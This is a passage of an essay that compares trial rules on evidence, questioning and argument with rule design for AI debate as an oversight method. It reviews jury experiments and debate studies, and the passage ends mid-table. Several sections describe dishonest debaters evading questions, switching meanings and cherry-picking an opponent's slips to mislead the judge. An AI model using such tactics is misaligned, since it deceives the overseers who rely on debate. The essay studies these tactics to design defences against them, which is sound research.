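Instead, a conviction for the same crime hurt the defendant most. The record had no significant effect on the defendant's credibility, which jurors rated at about 3 out of 10 with or without it, compared with about 7 for the other witnesses. Each combination had only 20 people, so the figures for the separate cases are rough. Together, they show that jurors used the record for the forbidden purpose, but not that they gave it too much weight. Wissler and Saks had deliberately made guilt ambiguous, so there was no correct conviction rate to compare with 75%.

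Another mock-jury experiment compared two kinds of proof of identity. Some jurors learned that both sides agreed that if anyone had committed the crime, it was the defendant. For others, the only proof of identity was a somewhat similar past conviction, which they were warned not to treat as evidence of his character. The first group convicted 33.1% of the time and the second 48.0%, despite its weaker proof. The second group's higher rate is hard to defend if the conviction could prove only identity. But those jurors may also have thought that a similar past crime made it more likely that a crime had happened at all, which is a logical inference even though the law forbids it.

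Results from other experiments vary widely. Laudan and Allen cite one in which a criminal record raised convictions from 17% to 40%, and another in which it made no difference after the jurors deliberated. They think real trials are a better guide than experiments.

### Records in real trials

In a 2009 paper, Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans analysed data from more than 300 felony trials in four US cities. Judges and jurors had filled in questionnaires, so the researchers could tell which defendants had criminal records and which juries had heard about those records. Laudan and Allen reproduce the conviction rates for defendants with records.

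| Defendants with records | Jury heard of the record | Jury did not hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Testified | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Did not testify | 72.7% | 71.4% |

Hearing about a defendant's criminal record seems to have made almost no difference to juries' verdicts. Yet in the same trials, juries convicted about 76% of defendants with records and 56% of those without.

Laudan and Allen offer two explanations. One is that jurors may work out who has a record. A defendant with a clean past can say so and can testify without risk, so silence looks suspicious. Among defendants without records, juries convicted 41% of those who testified and 70% of those who did not. The other is that police and prosecutors may put more work into cases against repeat offenders, and jurors may be responding to the stronger evidence. Laudan and Allen conclude that exclusion achieves little in either case, and that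 courts should tell jurors what the record contains instead of leaving them to imagine it.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Trial judges decided which records to admit, and defendants decided whether to testify, often with their records in mind, so the juries that heard records were not chosen at random. If judges excluded the most damaging records and exclusion worked, we would expect similar conviction rates. Laudan and Allen answer a related objection, that defence lawyers foresee how juries will react, by saying that the lawyers would have to be implausibly good at it. They also warn that some of the groups are small. Still, a known record does not ensure conviction, since juries acquitted about a fifth of the defendants whose records they heard.

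Eisenberg and Hans found that in close cases, jurors who knew of a defendant's criminal record were more likely to convict. Contrary to the legal assumption, these jurors did not find the defendant less credible or the evidence stronger. *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, infers that jurors don't treat an old robbery as proof of a new one. The law professor Sherry Colb argues in a FindLaw column that jurors who know of a record think guilt no more probable, but require less proof to convict.

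This resembles the danger Souter saw in *Old Chief*, that jurors would convict a bad man whether or not he was guilty this time. Laudan and Allen find a lower threshold reasonable because they think wrongly acquitting a repeat offender harms society more. Experiments on accuracy can't settle that question, because it depends on a judgement about how harmful a mistake is.

Withholding details of a defendant's record can also bias jurors. Macleod (2023) ran a mock trial based on *Old Chief*. Jurors who did not know what the earlier conviction was for rated a Black defendant more likely to be guilty than a white one, but the difference disappeared when the prosecutor told them more about it. Jurors given only the bare admission that Souter preferred had used a stereotype to fill in the missing details.

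Staying silent to keep a criminal record from the jury doesn't protect a defendant much either. Bellin concludes that silence hurts a defendant about as much as testifying and having a conviction revealed. He draws on real trials and mock-jury experiments, including his own with 400 people.

### Attacks on a track record

Past behaviour predicts future behaviour to some extent. Laudan and Allen cite figures for people released from US prisons in 1994. Within three years, police had rearrested 23% of the burglars for burglary, 13% of the robbers for robbery, and 2.5% of the rapists for sexual assault. Yet Rules 413 and 414 specially allow evidence of similar past crimes in sexual offence cases.

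Jurors can't work out from these rates alone how much weight to give a criminal record, because that also depends on how many innocent defendants have one. If the police start by looking at people with convictions, the innocent people they arrest will often have convictions too, so a record will be weaker evidence of guilt.

An AI debater might similarly tell the judge that its opponent gave wrong answers in four earlier debates. If the two debaters are copies of one model and the designers assign sides at random, this attack gives the judge no useful evidence, because both copies have the same history and earlier losses may reflect only the side each had to defend. Banning the attack would then not make the judge less accurate.

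The calculation changes if the debaters are different models that choose their own answers. Suppose one is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The better model is right and the other wrong on 36% of questions (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse happens on 6% (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, the odds are six to one in favour of the better model before either has argued. A person who needs the answer should want to know those odds. In training it may be better to hide them from the judge, because a judge who relied on reputation would reward the better model even when it was wrong.

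A laboratory whose results usually replicate also deserves more trust than one whose results usually fail, and a rule as broad as Rule 404 would exclude that information. The debate judge needs the source's error rate, because four mistakes in five attempts are far worse than four in five thousand, and a debater attacking the source has an incentive to omit the number of attempts. Macleod's result also counts against a compromise in which the judge learns that a source has a bad history but not what happened.

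An attack on a witness may change how the fact-finder reaches a verdict, even if it doesn't change the verdict itself. In a mock civil trial reported in *This Is Your Sword*, a witness's past conviction had no direct effect on the outcome or on the witness's credibility, but it seemed to lead jurors to think they had to believe one party over the other. A debate judge who thinks this way may stop checking the arguments and look for a debater to trust.

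### Hearsay

Under Rule 801, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies, such as the one for routine business records. In the cycling case, suppose a passer-by told the depot's receptionist that the van had gone through a red light. If the receptionist repeats this in court, it is hearsay when used to prove that the light was red, but not when used only to prove that the depot had received a complaint.

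The passer-by may have seen badly, misremembered, spoken unclearly or lied, and the company's lawyer can't question someone who isn't there. The receptionist may be unreliable too. The legal scholar Justin Sevier describes the fear behind the rule as a fear that jurors will focus on the witness in front of them and overlook the absent speaker's weaknesses.

Early experiments suggested that jurors give hearsay little weight. *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) describes two of them. In one, by Landsman and Rakos, mock jurors were no more likely to convict after strong hearsay than after none. In the other, by Miene and colleagues, jurors convicted less often after hearsay than after an eyewitness gave virtually the same facts, and adding hearsay to circumstantial evidence did not significantly change the conviction rate. If jurors do ignore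 hearsay, it makes little difference whether courts admit or exclude it.

Kovera and colleagues then ran an experiment that measured how accurate the testimony was. Three graduate students watched two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder* in which a lawyer meets his client. They described the scenes on video after one day, two days or a week. Six other students watched these videos and gave their own second-hand accounts a day or a week later. The researchers counted how many details of the film each account got right. The eyewitnesses got 30 right after one day, 20 after two days and 11 after a week. The second-hand witnesses averaged 13 after a day and fewer than 5 after a week.

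The mock jurors were 162 undergraduates deciding whether a lawyer had helped his client invent a defence. All of them saw an eyewitness testify, and most also saw a hearsay witness repeat a different eyewitness's account. Nobody told them how long the hearsay witnesses had waited before testifying.

Jurors trusted hearsay less overall, rating eyewitnesses an average of 5.36 for accuracy and hearsay witnesses 4.19. They could also tell stronger hearsay from weaker, rating hearsay witnesses who had waited a day 4.69 for accuracy and those who had waited a week 3.54. But their accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between the eyewitness who got 30 details right and the one who got 11, which fits earlier research showing that jurors judge eyewitness testimony poorly. Courts readily admit eyewitness testimony and are stricter with hearsay, even though these jurors judged hearsay better.

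The experiment is less reassuring about the error that the hearsay rule is meant to prevent. Jurors noticed when the witness in front of them had forgotten things, but there is no sign that they noticed when the absent eyewitness had. They rated the quality of testimony higher for hearsay witnesses who repeated the least accurate eyewitness than for those who repeated the most accurate one (5.13 to 4.76 after a short delay, and 4.38 to 2.69 after a long one). Each figure comes from a single hearsay witness, so some may have been better speakers. The type of witness made no difference to the verdicts, so the evidence that jurors judged well comes entirely from the ratings.

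In an AI debate, nearly every factual claim is hearsay in the legal sense. A debater who says that a clinical trial found no benefit from a drug is repeating what absent researchers wrote, and those researchers may be repeating what patients told them. Banning hearsay completely would leave debaters with little beyond logic and whatever the debate judge could check directly, and these experiments give no reason for a complete ban.

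The film experiment gives some reason to treat a bare attribution differently from a source that the debate judge can examine. "Experts at a leading hospital found no benefit" leaves out who the experts were, how many patients they studied and how they measured the result. Jurors in the experiment showed no sign of detecting weaknesses of this kind in an absent speaker's account. A fluent summary could hide them as well as a confident witness could, so a debater who relies on a source should at least have to show the passage that gives the basis for its claim.

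## Restrictions on how questions may be asked

Courts control questions as well as evidence, because excluding an item achieves little if a lawyer can put it into a question instead. If the cyclist's lawyer asked a witness "Wasn't this the driver's third collision?", the jurors would learn about the earlier two no matter how the witness answered. Many objections concern only a question's form, which the lawyer can fix by rephrasing, according to *Objections To Form*.

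### Four faults of form

*Checklist of common objections* (Saylor and Small, 2018), by a federal judge and a former prosecutor, describes 13 grounds for objecting to a question. Four of them carry over easily to AI debate. A leading question suggests the answer the lawyer wants. An argumentative question argues the case instead of asking for facts. A compound question asks several things at once or offers a limited choice of answers. The fourth kind of question assumes a fact that no evidence has yet established.

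Suppose the cyclist's lawyer is questioning a bystander who saw the crash.

| Fault | Improper question | Permitted rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "The light was red, wasn't it?" | "What colour was the light?" |
| Argumentative | "Wouldn't any decent driver have stopped?" | "What did the van do at the junction?" |
| Compound | "Did the van brake and sound its horn?" | "Did the van brake?", then "Did it sound its horn?" |
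| Assumes an unproved fact | "What did the driver do when his phone rang?" | "Did you hear a phone?" |

A "yes" to the compound question might cover both halves or only one. A witness who answers the question about the phone leaves the jurors believing that it rang. An argumentative question serves mainly to persuade the fact-finder, as the Objections Guidebook's *Argumentative Question* (2022) explains, so the answer hardly matters.

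A small change in wording can fix an improper question. In an example from *Procedure for Witness Examination*, a lawyer asks whether the defendant didn't say he would refuse to deliver some goods. The lawyer can instead ask what the defendant said about delivery, adding "if anything" to avoid assuming that he said something.

An honest side loses very little by rewording a question, because if the light was red, the bystander can still say so. A screener in an AI debate could also detect most of these faults by reading the question alone, whereas Rule 403 would require it to estimate how much a piece of evidence should count. The screener would need to check the record only when a question assumes a fact.

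### Who may lead whom

Under *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence*, lawyers should not ask leading questions of a witness they have called (direct examination) "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". The judge should ordinarily allow leading questions when the other side questions that witness (cross-examination). Lawyers may also ask leading questions of a witness they have called who is hostile, is the opposing party, or is identified with the opposing party.

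The facts are supposed to come from the witness. The UNC School of Government's *Witness Examination* explains that a friendly witness may simply accept the version of events in the lawyer's question. The jurors would then hear the lawyer's account from the witness. On cross-examination, the witness usually has reason to resist. Courts assume that such a witness is less open to suggestion, according to *Leading Questions*, a chapter of a legal treatise.

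Whether a lawyer may ask leading questions depends on whose side the witness is on. The depot manager works for the van company, so the cyclist's lawyer may ask him leading questions even though she called him. When the company's own lawyer then questions him, the trial judge may forbid leading questions. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2010) call the company lawyer's questioning "cross-examination in form only and not in fact".

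The same notes list further exceptions for children, for witnesses who can recall nothing more, and for undisputed preliminary matters. Judges evidently regard a leading question as a minor fault. Appeal courts had almost never been willing to overturn a verdict because of leading questions, so the drafters worded the rule as a suggestion.

Rule 611 also limits cross-examination to the subjects of the direct examination and the witness's credibility, unless the trial judge allows more. The Supreme Court submitted a version that allowed cross-examination on anything relevant, but Congress restored the limit to keep trials orderly. Critics quoted in the U.S. Code notes complained that lawyers bickered endlessly over which questions fell within the limit.

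### Whether wording changes the answer

The best-known experiment on question wording also used car crashes. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, or the same question with one of four other verbs. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed affected the estimates less. In the films with known speeds, the students estimated 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40 mph crashes.

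The verb might have changed what the students remembered, or only which number they picked when unsure. To find out, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of an accident and asked them a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had answered the "smashed" question said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had answered the "hit" question and 6 of the 50 who had answered neither. Loftus and Palmer concluded that information from the question had become part of the students' memory of the accident.

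In courtroom terms, the "smashed" question is closer to a question that assumes a fact than to a leading question. It is an open question about speed, but the verb is suggestive. A screener that checked only for endings like "wasn't it?" would miss it.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people online and found no overall difference in speed estimates between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". Yet when people in the second comparison were asked what the words implied about a different accident, they put "smashed" at about 59 mph and "contacted" at 18. Several earlier attempts also failed, and others found the effect only among young teenagers or when the setting of the accident was unfamiliar. FORRT's catalogue entry *Reconstruction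 of automobile destruction* lists another failure, in a test using a collision in sport.

Holmes and colleagues found that people who wrote shorter descriptions of the crash were more likely to be influenced by the verb in the question. They had not planned this analysis, but it gave the same result in both experiments. A suggestion may plausibly have more effect when someone remembers less.

A replication in about 20 languages is now being prepared. Zwaan, one of its organisers, reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Elizabeth Loftus recalls the students may have heard glass breaking on the soundtrack. That could explain why some of them remembered glass, but not why the "smashed" group did so more often, since every group watched the same film.

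The evidence that one verb can alter an adult's memory now looks weak. The restriction on leading a friendly witness doesn't depend on that evidence, because a willing witness can adopt the lawyer's version without any change in memory. Stronger suggestion has clearer effects, at least on children. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children's accuracy was 85% under proper interviewing and 59% under suggestive questioning. Children who corrected the interviewer were more accurate, and those who gave answers without substance were less accurate.

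### Whether cross-examination exposes error or creates it

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), a trainee barrister cross-examined witnesses after about four weeks. The witnesses changed many of their answers, including correct ones, and became less accurate overall. Wade and Spearing (2022), in *The effect of cross-examination style questions on adult eyewitness accuracy*, found that the harm depends on the type of question and on how confident the witness is. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* reports that children gave way to barristers' challenges less often when a trained intermediary assisted them.

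In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023) tested whether cross-examination helps the fact-finder see which witnesses to doubt, even if it doesn't improve the testimony. They used eyewitnesses who had been told that they had identified the right person. Such feedback makes mistaken witnesses hard to tell from accurate ones, and cross-examination did not solve this problem.

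Language models may respond to cross-examination quite differently from people. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 5,600 times to act as a juror in a case where a masked man had fired a shot during an attempted shop robbery. A firearms expert had compared the bullet with the defendant's gun, and the researchers varied how he phrased his conclusion and whether a defence lawyer cross-examined him. The cross-examination showed that he relied on personal judgement, had no formal rule for what counted as a match, and did not know of a 2016 report by presidential science advisers that questioned the method. He also claimed that he never made mistakes.

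GPT-4o convicted in 521 of 2,800 runs (19%) without the cross-examination and in 4 of 2,800 with it. Human mock jurors in the earlier experiment that Pompedda and colleagues copied had barely reacted to the same cross-examination.

The questions also brought in new information, which may explain some of their effect. In half of the runs, the researchers gave GPT-4o the 2016 report and addressed the model as an expert juror. It convicted once in those runs and 524 times in the others. Even with no questioning of the expert, written criticism thus reduced convictions about as much as cross-examination did.

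We also don't know whether the verdicts became more accurate, because the case has no correct answer. But when the expert called the comparison inconclusive, cross-examination slightly raised GPT-4o's estimate of how likely it was that the defendant had fired the gun. That seems sensible, because an expert's failure to find a match means less if the expert is unreliable.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

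The debate experiments that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 used cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their words meant. Human debaters argued over tricky physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. In the early, unstructured debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with a new question. The researchers then limited each round to one claim from the previous round, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguity.

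One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but whether the tub overflows depends on the total displaced by the ice and air together. The debater switched between these meanings when challenged, using the ice alone to defend the claim about displacement and the ice with the air to defend the claim about overflowing. Each side had only 250 characters per round, too few to explain the switch reliably to a judge new to the subject.

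Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The questioner picks something the opponent wrote and asks about it, and a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, answers. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the questioner can later show it to the judge in place of an argument. The copy has not seen the later rounds, so it can't choose a meaning to suit them. If copies consistently choose one meaning, the questioner attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If they choose different meanings, the questioner shows the judge the contradiction.

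Their simplest example uses prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four) and supports this by counting two "between 5 and 10". The questioner asks whether that range includes 5, and either answer exposes the mistake. If it does, the debater has counted 5 twice, because the lower range already included it, and if it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7.

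Unlike software, human debaters can't be copied and restored in this way, so the researchers proposed replaying the debate from the disputed point or having an absent teammate answer from the notes made so far.

In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends what the method can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. The proof assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues reported that the method looked promising in practice on several physics examples, which is thin support given that they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time.

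They also listed problems that cross-examination did not solve. A debater may answer so vaguely that no contradiction appears. They hoped that a debater who wouldn't commit to a claim under questioning couldn't rely on it later, because the opponent could quote the evasion. A harder problem is that cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, because the questioner doesn't know what to ask about. Beth Barnes, playing both sides, used a principle of fluid flow to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

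Training might also become unstable. The rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the debater, opponent and copies are all the same model. The researchers suspected that this game has no stable solution.

Letting the questioner ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show has another weakness. Suppose an honest debater misstates its meaning 5% of the time, independently each time. The chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An opponent who showed only the slip could make the honest debater look evasive. If the judge also saw how many of the ten answers agreed, they could distinguish a single stray answer from a five-to-five split.

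### Question rules for AI debate

Prolonged questioning can't wear down a restored copy, but the wording of a single question might still influence its answer. *Loftus & Palmer 2.0* (2025), a blog post, adapts the speed experiment to an AI model. The model sees a picture of a crash and estimates the cars' speed 100 times for each of five verbs used in the question. Because the picture stays in view, the experiment tests whether a word can outweigh visible evidence, not whether it can alter a memory. A debater's copy is in a similar position because it can see its own earlier text.

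Wording affected GPT-4o's verdicts in the firearms study, though this was the wording of testimony, not of questions. In the runs without cross-examination, GPT-4o convicted 24.5% of the time when the expert only identified the defendant's gun. It convicted 36.8% of the time when he added that he had done so "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", although the phrase reports no further test. Designers could check debaters for the same weakness by asking fresh copies the same question in neutral and leading forms and counting how often the answers differ. On problems with known solutions, they could also check whether leading questions made the answers better or worse.

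A debater questioning its opponent should be free to ask leading questions, since the opponent has reason to resist, and questions that offer a choice. Barnes and colleagues would settle the iceberg dispute by asking whether the debater means the ice and air or only the ice. Saylor and Small classify such questions as compound, but forbidding them would remove the most direct way to pin down a definition. The opponent must be able to answer "neither" and explain what is wrong with the question, as the more accurate children did with their interviewers.

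Debate formats should ban questions that join several claims, because a bare "yes" leaves unclear which claims the opponent accepts, and cross-examination is meant to remove that ambiguity. Trial lawyers follow this rule for their own benefit. Herron's *Cross Examination*, a public defender's training presentation, recommends asking about one fact per question and leaving argument for the closing speech. Debaters should also have to cite support from the record or the opponent's own statements for any fact their questions assume. Argumentative questions would let debaters get around limits on their speeches, so a format with word limits should count questions towards those limits.

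The OpenAI rules already include a limit on the scope of questions similar to the one in Rule 611, since each question must concern a particular earlier statement. A program can check this, which avoids most disputes about scope.

Stricter rules make sense when a debater questions a cooperative source, such as another model that it has asked to read a clinical trial. If the debater asks, "The trial found no benefit, did it?", the source may just repeat the debater's claim, and the debate judge may then count one opinion twice. The debater should have to ask what the trial found. It should also have to disclose every version of the question it tried, because otherwise it could keep rephrasing until the source agreed. Whether a source is cooperative depends on what it gains from its answers, just as the depot manager's loyalty matters more than which side called him to testify.

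The judge in a debate has the most reason to ask neutral questions. Debaters trained to win will treat "Isn't the sample too small?" as a sign of what the judge already thinks, and both may build their next arguments on it. "How large was the sample, and is that enough?" avoids the hint but asks two questions at once. The judge can instead ask for the size first, then ask each debater separately what follows from it. If a debater evades the open question, the judge can insist on a yes or no, much as a lawyer may ask a hostile witness leading questions.

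## Restrictions on what advocates may say in argument

Lawyers address the jury directly in two speeches. The opening statement previews what the evidence will show, and the closing argument, given after the evidence, tells the jurors what to conclude from it. If courts did not restrict these speeches, the cyclist's lawyer could first mention a third collision in her closing argument, when no witness could contradict her. Medwed points out in *Closing the Door on Misconduct* that closing argument is a lawyer's last opportunity to convince the jurors, which tempts lawyers to play on their emotions.

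### The limits on argument

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. Under Model Rule 3.4(e), a lawyer at trial may not raise irrelevant matters or matters that admissible evidence will not support. The lawyer also may not claim personal knowledge of a disputed fact unless testifying as a witness, or give a personal opinion on who deserves to win, whether a witness is honest, or whether a defendant is guilty.

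In the cycling case, the cyclist's lawyer may argue that jurors should believe the bystander because he had a clear view of the lights. She may not add that she has met hundreds of witnesses and can tell he is honest. Lawyers call this vouching, and it amounts to testimony from someone the company's lawyer can't cross-examine.

Courts also forbid lawyers to appeal to passion or misstate the law. The cyclist's lawyer can't tell the jurors that the company must prove its driver was careful, because the cyclist has the burden of proof.

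Advocates also may not make the "golden rule" argument, which asks jurors to imagine themselves as the victim and, in a civil case, to award what they would want for the same pain. Blumberg (2024), in *The Golden Rule*, could not find where the ban came from but found several justifications for it, including that the argument turns jurors into partisans for the plaintiff. Federal appeal courts disagree about whether the ban covers arguments about who was at fault or only arguments about damages. In Colorado, the argument is improper in civil cases and in criminal cases other than death penalty sentencing, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *The "Golden Rule" Argument*.

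A closing argument from Georgia in the 1970s illustrates some of these faults. A jury had convicted William Anthony Brooks of murdering a young woman, and the prosecutor wanted a death sentence. Brooks later challenged 12 of the prosecutor's statements. *Instructions as a Safeguard Against Prosecutorial Misconduct* (Platania and Small, 2010) lists them in full, and the table gives five.

| Possible fault | What the prosecutor said |
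|---|---|
| Personal opinion | "I believe in the death penalty, I think it's necessary" |
| Facts outside the record | In seven and a half years, he had sought the death penalty fewer than a dozen times |
| Appeal to passion | Brooks was a "cancer on the body of society" |
| Appeal to fear | "Whose daughter will it be next time?" |
| Misstating the jury's role | "Brooks himself pulled the switch on the day he murdered the victim" |

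The remark about earlier cases is the least obvious fault. The jurors hear that an experienced official has compared this murder with many others and found it among the worst, but they can't check that comparison, and the defence has had no chance to test it.

### How rarely a breach overturns a verdict

In *Berger v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for conspiracy involving counterfeit money. The prosecutor had told the jurors that he knew a witness could identify Berger, although she had not clearly done so in court. The Court reasoned that jurors generally trust prosecutors to be fair, so a prosecutor's claims of personal knowledge are likely to carry much weight "when they should properly carry none" (quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Official Misconduct*). But the misconduct had gone on throughout the trial and the case against Berger was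 weak. The Court said it might have decided differently if the evidence had been strong.

In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), the US Supreme Court condemned a prosecutor's closing argument but, by five votes to four, let the conviction stand. At a murder trial in Florida, the prosecutor had called Willie Darden an animal and said he wished he could see him with his face blown away by a shotgun. Florida's highest court had also disapproved of the argument but upheld the conviction and death sentence, according to the text of the case on Justia. The US Supreme Court asked whether the remarks had "so infected the trial with unfairness" that the conviction denied Darden due process. The majority thought they had not, partly because the prosecutor had not misstated the evidence, the trial judge had told the jurors that arguments were not evidence, and the proof of guilt was strong.

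Brooks also lost an appeal over his prosecutor's speech. The federal appeal court considered some statements excessive but voted 10 to 3 to uphold the death sentence, reasoning that the jury would have imposed it anyway. Other breaches lead to a new trial. In *Delaware Olds, Inc. v. Dixon* (Duffy, 1976), a civil assault case, Delaware's Supreme Court ordered one because the plaintiff's lawyer had used the golden rule argument. The trial court had wanted to retry only the amount of damages, but the Supreme Court included liability too.

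Courts have good reason to avoid retrials, which are expensive and may rely on fading memories, so they have to guess whether a remark changed the verdict. The designers of an AI debate can test this by running the debate judge with and without the remark, as they can for disputed evidence.

### Inference, stories and charts

Lawyers have a lot of freedom within these limits. In a passage Blumberg quotes, the California Supreme Court has held that a lawyer may argue vigorously for any reasonable inference from the evidence. The other side can't complain that the reasoning is faulty or the deductions illogical, because the jury decides that. Lawyers may also use analogies, choose what to emphasize and leave things out. Caldwell, Perrin and Frost, in *The Art and Architecture of Closing Argument*, describe working "selectively recalled testimony into a comprehensive theme" as one of a trial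 lawyer's skills.

Stories can help jurors as well as persuade them. Under the story model, jurors build a narrative from the evidence and choose the verdict that fits it best. *Diverging Decisions* describes an experiment in which mock jurors' decisions matched the evidence better when they heard it in chronological order than when it was sorted by legal issue. A debate format that banned narrative might therefore make a judge less accurate.

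Diagrams, models and computer simulations can be evidence or argument. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) explain in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that federal courts had no written standard for illustrative aids until December 2024. Under *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2024), a court may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its usefulness in helping the fact-finder understand the evidence or argument. Rule 403 uses the same test for evidence, but weighs probative value instead of usefulness.

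An illustrative aid is not evidence, so jurors can't take it into deliberations unless all parties agree or the court finds good cause. The parties must still enter it in the record when practicable, which lets an appeal court see what the jurors saw. A chart that a party offers to prove the contents of a mass of documents does count as evidence and falls under a separate rule. The new rule on illustrative aids also covers opening statements and closing arguments, according to Trial Magazine.

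Suppose an AI debater condenses 40 clinical trials into a table. If a program can recompute the table from the trial reports, the debate judge could treat it as evidence. If the debater chose which trials to include or rated their quality, the table is closer to an illustrative aid, and the judge should see it labelled as the debater's own work. The designers could also remove such tables from the transcript before the final decision, so the judge has to go back to the reports.

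### Experiments on opening and closing speeches

Lawyers sometimes promise evidence in an opening statement and never produce it. In a mock trial run by Pyszczynski and colleagues (1981), the defence lawyer promised evidence of innocence that never came. Jurors who heard the promise were more favourable to the defendant, unless the prosecutor reminded them in closing that the lawyer had not kept it. The opponent's reply was enough to correct the error, and the designers of AI debate hope replies will do the same there.

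In *Due Process and the Death Penalty*, Platania and Moran (1999) tested the effect of the prosecutor's closing argument from the Brooks case. More than 300 people eligible for jury service watched a video based on the sentencing hearing. Some heard the actual argument, while others heard a version without the 12 challenged statements. Those who heard the statements recommended death significantly more often.

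This casts doubt on the appeal court's confidence that the statements made no difference. But the two versions also differed in how much argument for a death sentence they contained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of improper argument from that of extra argument. The mock jurors also saw only a short account of the crime, which may have made the speech more influential.

Platania and Small later showed every participant the speech with all 12 statements and varied what the trial judge said afterwards. They began with 50 people in each group but left out those whose views on the death penalty would have disqualified them as jurors.

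| What the trial judge said about the speech | Recommended death | People left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 38 (63%) | 12 |
| General warning against sympathy, passion and prejudice | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 |
| Warning that named the kinds of improper statement | 13 of 47 (28%) | 3 |

The specific warning appears to have helped a great deal, but the exclusions were very uneven, and the people excluded were more likely to favour life in prison. If all of them had stayed in and chosen life, the death-sentence rates would have been 48% with no warning, 34% with the general warning and 26% with the specific one. The specific warning would still have done clearly better than no warning, but its advantage over the general warning would have shrunk from 25 percentage points to 8. Because everyone heard the improper statements, the experiment doesn't show how much harm they did.

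Choices that the rules allow can also affect how well a lawyer does, even when they add no evidence. *The Influence of Jurors Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011) lists a study by Spiecker and Worthington (2003) among the few on closing arguments. They varied how lawyers organised their speeches in a mock civil trial. The plaintiff's lawyer did better by telling a story in the opening and going through the legal requirements in the closing than by telling a story in both. Telling a story in both speeches was also the weakest approach for the defence.

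In a more recent experiment, Healy, Miller and Yang (2025), in *Words Matter*, had 273 people read about a woman who blamed her cancer on a company that had leaked chemicals into her water. Each person then read one of four closing statements by her lawyer, which described the company positively or negatively and in concrete or abstract terms. With concrete wording, readers put the likelihood that the company had caused the cancer at 72.2 out of 100 after the negative version and 53.0 after the positive one. With abstract wording, the figures were 64.5 and 59.0, which was not a reliable difference.

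The versions differed in content as well as wording, so this is weaker evidence that vivid wording sways jurors than it appears. The concrete negative version accused the company of destroying documents, while the abstract one said only that it was "not upfront" about its pollution tests. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have reacted to the more serious accusation. If they did, a rule that limits lawyers to the record would address the problem better than a rule about tone.

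### Checked quotations in place of a record

AI debates have no trial judge to admit exhibits, but a program can check whether a debater's quotation exactly matches the source text. This gives the debate judge some evidence that doesn't depend on either debater's word. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this arrangement with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

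The debates used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, with questions that most people answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but correctly with unlimited time. Judges saw each question with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

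The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. In each debate, one side had to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one. Each side wrote its opening statement without seeing the other's. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, and had to give a probability for each answer and decide whether to continue.

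Judges received a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* was their final probability for the right answer and *t* was the number of times they had chosen to continue. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. A judge who continued twice would score about −0.25 if 90% sure of the right answer and about −3.4 if 90% sure of the wrong one. This scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting their true confidence and for stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

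For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser had twice a debater's character limit, so each round could contain as much text as a round of debate. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round | Judge's average score |
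|---|---|---|---|---|---|
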